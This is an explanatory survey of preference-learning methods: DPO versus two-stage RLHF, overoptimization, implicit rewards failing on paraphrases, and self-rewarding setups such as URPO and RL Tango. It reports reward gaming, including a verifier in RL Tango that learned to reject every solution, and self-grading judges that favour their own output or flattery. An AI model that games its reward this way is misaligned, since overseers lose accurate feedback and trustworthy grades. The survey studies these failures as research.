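DPO starts from the KL-penalized optimum, in which a response's probability is its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. As Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *SafeDPO*, taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \;+\; \log Z(x)\Big].$$

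Nobody can calculate the last term for a language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels. Putting the policy being trained, $\pi$, in place of the optimum turns the reward model's loss into a loss on the policy:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

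Suppose the reference policy gives response A 20% of the time and response B 10%, and training has changed these to 30% and 5%. A is now 1.5 times as likely as before and B half as likely. At $\beta=1$, A's implicit reward exceeds B's by $\log 3$, or about 1.1, which predicts that people choose A 75% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the difference is 0.11 and the prediction is 53%. If people choose A more often than predicted, training moves the two probabilities further apart.

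### When the two methods agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and the two-stage method produce the same policy if both optimize exactly, the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, and the network can represent the best-fitting policy. The result holds regardless of how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible responses. Under these ideal conditions, merging the two models therefore gives no protection against poor coverage.

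Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask what happens when one of the models is too limited to fit the truth. For example, suppose that the reference policy gives three responses equally often, that $\beta=1$, and that the true rewards are 5 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. A limited network has to treat A and B alike.

If only the policy is limited, the two-stage method averages the rewards of A and B, which gives 2, and favours both over C by that amount. DPO averages people's choices instead. They pick A over C 99% of the time and B over C 27% of the time, so the average is 63%, which corresponds to a reward advantage over C of only 0.54. The comparisons understate how much better A is than C because a preference rate can't exceed 100%. The table gives the average true reward of the resulting policies with unlimited data.

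| | Reward model tells A from B | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy tells A from B | Both methods: 4.95 | Two-stage: 1.55; DPO: 4.95 |
| Policy can't | Two-stage: 1.87; DPO: 1.55 | Both methods: 1.55 |

Shi and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When only the policy is limited, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, and collecting new comparisons of the policy's own responses may not close the gap. When only the reward model is limited, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method. If both are limited in the same way, ordinary DPO and the two-stage method perform equally well, but DPO with new comparisons can outperform them. If their limits differ, either method can do better.

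DPO also has more to learn from limited data. A reward model only has to score a finished response, whereas a policy chooses one word at a time, so the probability of its first word has to reflect how good every possible continuation is and how likely the reference policy is to write it. A simple reward can therefore require complicated word probabilities.

Shi and colleagues construct a two-word task in which part of the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's error can shrink roughly as $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO needs about 14 times as many comparisons, ignoring constants. But achieving the faster rate requires searching for the best small set of features, which is impractical when there are many features. The error bound for their practical method is too loose to prove an advantage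 at the sample sizes where DPO's lower bound applies. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that DPO leads to overoptimization even though it never searches for responses that a separate model overrates. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell, the same pattern seen with separate reward models. With the loosest limits on divergence, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did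 best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest degraded least, especially with IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever-larger one. Within each model size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons was almost unrelated to how often the policy's summaries won. Training statistics were therefore little help in deciding when to stop.

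This happens because the loss doesn't determine how much probability goes to responses that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. One person preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and the data contain no other comparisons. The loss is lowest when the first two responses have equal implicit rewards. If the reference policy is uniform, the model can achieve this by giving each of them 50% probability, or by giving each of them 1% and the third response 98%, even though nobody has judged the third.

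A separate reward model would also have to extrapolate to score the third response. But in the second stage of RLHF, the policy generates responses, and a KL penalty applies to those it has made more likely. DPO's loss is computed only on responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly penalize moving probability to an unseen one. In a small simulation with a single comparison, DPO gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the probabilities of both compared sequences fell.

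Penalties such as Huang and colleagues' chi-squared term can reduce this problem. According to Swamy and colleagues, adding a KL penalty measured on the policy's own samples narrows but doesn't close the gap with methods that train on those samples.

Kim and colleagues try to build a safety guarantee into DPO. They set the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity, so the optimal policy never gives one. In practice, they do this by editing the comparisons. If people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, they swap the labels, and if both responses were unsafe, they discard the pair. They prove that the edited data lead to the same optimum, provided the reference policy gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. On a public safety benchmark, the method made responses substantially safer and kept them competitively helpful. But a trained network only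 approximates the optimum, and it can't learn to avoid either response from a pair that was discarded. The loss also doesn't cover unsafe responses that were never in the dataset.

### Implicit rewards and exact wording

Even for scoring responses, the policy's probabilities have a weakness, because they can change for responses that the training data don't cover. Suppose the possible answers to a question are "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Nope", each with probability 25%, and the training data contain only the preference for "Yes" over "No". If training raises the network's raw score for "Yes" by 1 and lowers the one for "No" by 1, their probabilities become 53% and 7%. "Sure" and "Nope" both fall to 20%, but their implicit rewards are still equal, so the policy has learned nothing about whether people would prefer "Sure" or "Nope".

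*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves this result for one-token responses when only the network's last layer is trained. An ordinary reward model can do better because it scores the network's internal representation of the response. If "Sure" and "Yes" have similar representations, raising the score of one raises the score of the other.

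With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than chance. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that expressed agreement with a statement over four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another that means the same thing.

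They then compared the two kinds on larger datasets, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The figures are average accuracies on held-out comparisons.

| Training data | Test | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same subjects, new wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
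| Mathematics | Similar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Same subject, new wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward was clearly better in one case, when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues have not established why. A developer who expects new subjects might therefore prefer the implicit reward, but its weakness on new wordings is a good reason to avoid it if the policy is expected to find them. This weakness bears directly on safety because optimization does produce new wordings.

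### When judging is easier than writing

A separate reward model can improve a DPO policy without new human feedback. Swamy and colleagues trained both models from the same starting point on the same comparisons of summaries. The DPO policy then wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Another round of DPO on these pairs raised the policy's win rate.

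Generating summaries can't create information about what people want, so the first round of DPO must have left some of the information in the comparisons unused. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn from the comparisons a simple rule for judging summaries, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write by that rule. DPO has to find the right policy among all possible ones, including many that aren't optimal for any simple rule.

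They tested the idea by making writing about as easy as judging. When summaries were only two words long, the extra round raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In another test, the score measured overlap with a particular human-written summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. The extra round brought no improvement in that test.

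Razin and colleagues dispute the related claim that implicit rewards are less accurate because the model must also learn to generate good responses. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the probability of producing a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the margin is $2\beta$, a one-in-a-billion chance of a correct response rises to at most about seven in a billion.

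They also trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. The implicit reward model identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the ordinary reward model, but the implicit model couldn't produce any valid routes itself.

The two papers are compatible, because one explains why DPO produces weaker policies and the other explains why implicit rewards misjudge responses. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating responses may affect the policies. In either case, a separate reward model has the advantage of being simpler to learn, and that advantage should shrink on tasks where judging a response is as hard as generating one.

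### One network that writes and grades

A language model can also judge answers in words. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues called self-rewarding language models. In each round, a model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them when prompted to act as a judge, and then trains to prefer the answers it graded higher. Later researchers pointed out that the model's judging may fall behind its writing, which stalls progress. They had the model grade its own grading as well, but the training signal still came from the model itself.

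URPO adds outside evidence. One network learns from three kinds of task, all with GRPO, the algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt:

- On mathematics and coding problems, a program checks the answer.
- On preference data, the network reads several existing responses and writes a score for each. Its reward depends on how well the scores match a ranking by people or other AI models.
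- On open-ended prompts, the network writes eight responses, scores all eight in a single text, and uses the scores directly as rewards for writing.

For preference data, the reward is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. If the network scores four responses and gets one of the six pairs wrong, the reward is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. The open-ended prompts are added only after 100 training steps, so that the network learns to judge before its judgements are used as rewards. Training uses no KL penalty.

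The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The comparison system trained its policy with a separate, frozen reward model that also wrote out its scores. The table shows answer quality as judged by GPT-4o, and judging accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs.

| Training | Answer quality | Mathematics | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 42.24 | 32.66 | 83.55 |
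| URPO, all three kinds of task | 44.84 | 35.66 | – |
| URPO without open-ended prompts | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| URPO without checkable problems | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| URPO without preference data | – | – | 62.39 |

The unified model's judging score of 85.15 came from a version that never graded its own answers and wrote poor ones. Lu and colleagues cite this score as evidence that their model judges better than the reward model it replaces, but the version trained without checkable problems is better evidence. It beat the separate system at both writing and judging, though its mathematics was worse. With two other base models, URPO improved answer quality by 2.5 and 5.3 points but raised the mathematics average for only one.

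These gains may not come from sharing a network. The unified model also trained on preference data that the comparison policy did not, and its judge kept training while the separate one was frozen. Comparing against a separate judge trained on the same data mixture and updated at the same pace would show how much the sharing contributed.

*RL Tango* (2025) comes close to that design for mathematics. It alternates between training two networks, a generator that writes step-by-step solutions and a verifier that comments on each step and gives an overall verdict. The verifier earns a reward when its verdict agrees with a check of the final answer, and a smaller one for correct formatting. Nobody labels individual steps. The generator earns 1 for a correct final answer. It also earns $1/K$ for each step the verifier marks correct and loses $1/K$ for each marked incorrect, where $K$ is the number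 of steps. The algorithm standardizes these two rewards separately and takes their weighted average.

Early in training, the verifier began to reject every solution. Most solutions were wrong, so always answering "incorrect" earned nearly full reward but gave the generator no useful guidance. The researchers fixed this by weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size, so that the rarer class counted more. If one solution in ten is correct, each correct solution counts three times as much as an incorrect one.

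*RL Tango* achieved an average relative improvement of 25.5% on five sets of competition problems and 7.3% on four other kinds of reasoning task, compared with training on final answers alone. Its verifier was also better at finding errors in individual steps than any previous model of its size.

| | URPO | RL Tango |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters shared by writer and judge | All | None |
| What trains the judge | Rankings from outside the model | A check of the final answer |
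| What trains the writer on mathematics | A check of the final answer | The same check, plus the judge's view of each step |
| What trains the writer on open-ended prompts | The network's own scores | No such prompts |

*RL Tango* and URPO both improved their judges with outside evidence, as Cooper did when a program chose its training examples. They differ most in what happens when the judge is wrong. In *RL Tango*, the answer check still rewards the generator for a correct solution that the verifier marked down, whereas on URPO's open-ended prompts nothing overrides the network's score.

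### Shared blind spots

Suppose a network has learned the wrong dose of a drug and states it in six of eight answers. If the network grades all eight using the same wrong dose, the six wrong answers score higher than the two correct ones, and training makes the wrong dose more common. A judge with the right dose would score the two correct answers higher.

The risk depends on how often the writer and the judge are wrong about the same questions. If each is wrong on a share $p$ of questions and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong on a share

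$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

If the policy and the reward model each err with probability $p = 0.1$, the chance that both err is 1% for independent errors, 5.5% for a correlation of 0.5 and 10% for identical errors. A separate reward model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the policy's. Developers often train both from the same initial model and on the same data, as Swamy and colleagues note, so the correlation may be high even when the two models are separate.

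URPO provides some evidence of how self-grading affects judgement. Without preference data, training raised the network's overall judging accuracy only from 57.2 to 62.4, and lowered its accuracy on the safety questions from 65.8 to 61.4. Training on preference data together with self-graded prompts raised the safety score to 88.7, slightly above the separate reward model's 86.9. The shared network could therefore judge safety well, but only with outside preference data. However, these scores measure how well the network judges other models' responses, while the objection concerns mistakes in its own.

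In a closer test, Swamy and colleagues used a DPO policy's implicit reward to choose the best of several summaries the policy had written. This raised the policy's win rate, so it could detect some of its own weaker summaries. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked the summaries significantly better. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gap came from blind spots shared by the policy and its implicit reward, because the separate model also computed its scores differently.

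Recent models still misjudge their own work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model might favour its own style, or it might fail to see what makes the human work better. Asking it to compare the human work with equally weak output from an unrelated model would help to distinguish between these explanations.

In URPO, a fixed bonus for the network's own work would do no harm on open-ended prompts, because the network wrote all eight responses and GRPO rewards only the differences between their scores. For the same reason, the network gains nothing by grading all of them more generously. A preference that varies between responses is dangerous, however. If the network gives the highest scores to the responses most typical of its own style, training will make its writing steadily more uniform.

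### What a separate reward model offers

Engineers can make a separate reward model more independent of the policy by training it on comparisons that the policy never sees, or by starting it from a different pretraining run. In Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, using different pretraining runs reduced but didn't remove the flaws that the reward models shared. Engineers can't do either when one network is both policy and reward model.

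A separate reward model also makes failures easier to diagnose, because engineers can check how it scores a bad response. With DPO, they learn nothing new from this check, because a high implicit reward for a flattering response means only that training made the response more likely. They would have to go back to the preference comparisons to find out why. A network that writes out its grades is easier to check, but retraining it to grade flattery more harshly will also change how it writes, perhaps in ways nobody intended.

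Finally, a frozen reward model gives the same response the same score throughout training, and the policy can't influence its standard within a round. URPO's standard can change with every update, including updates meant only to improve mathematics. Engineers could restore a fixed target by freezing a copy of the merged network and using it to score responses for a while. This would require keeping a second network in memory, and the copy would start with all of the merged network's blind spots.
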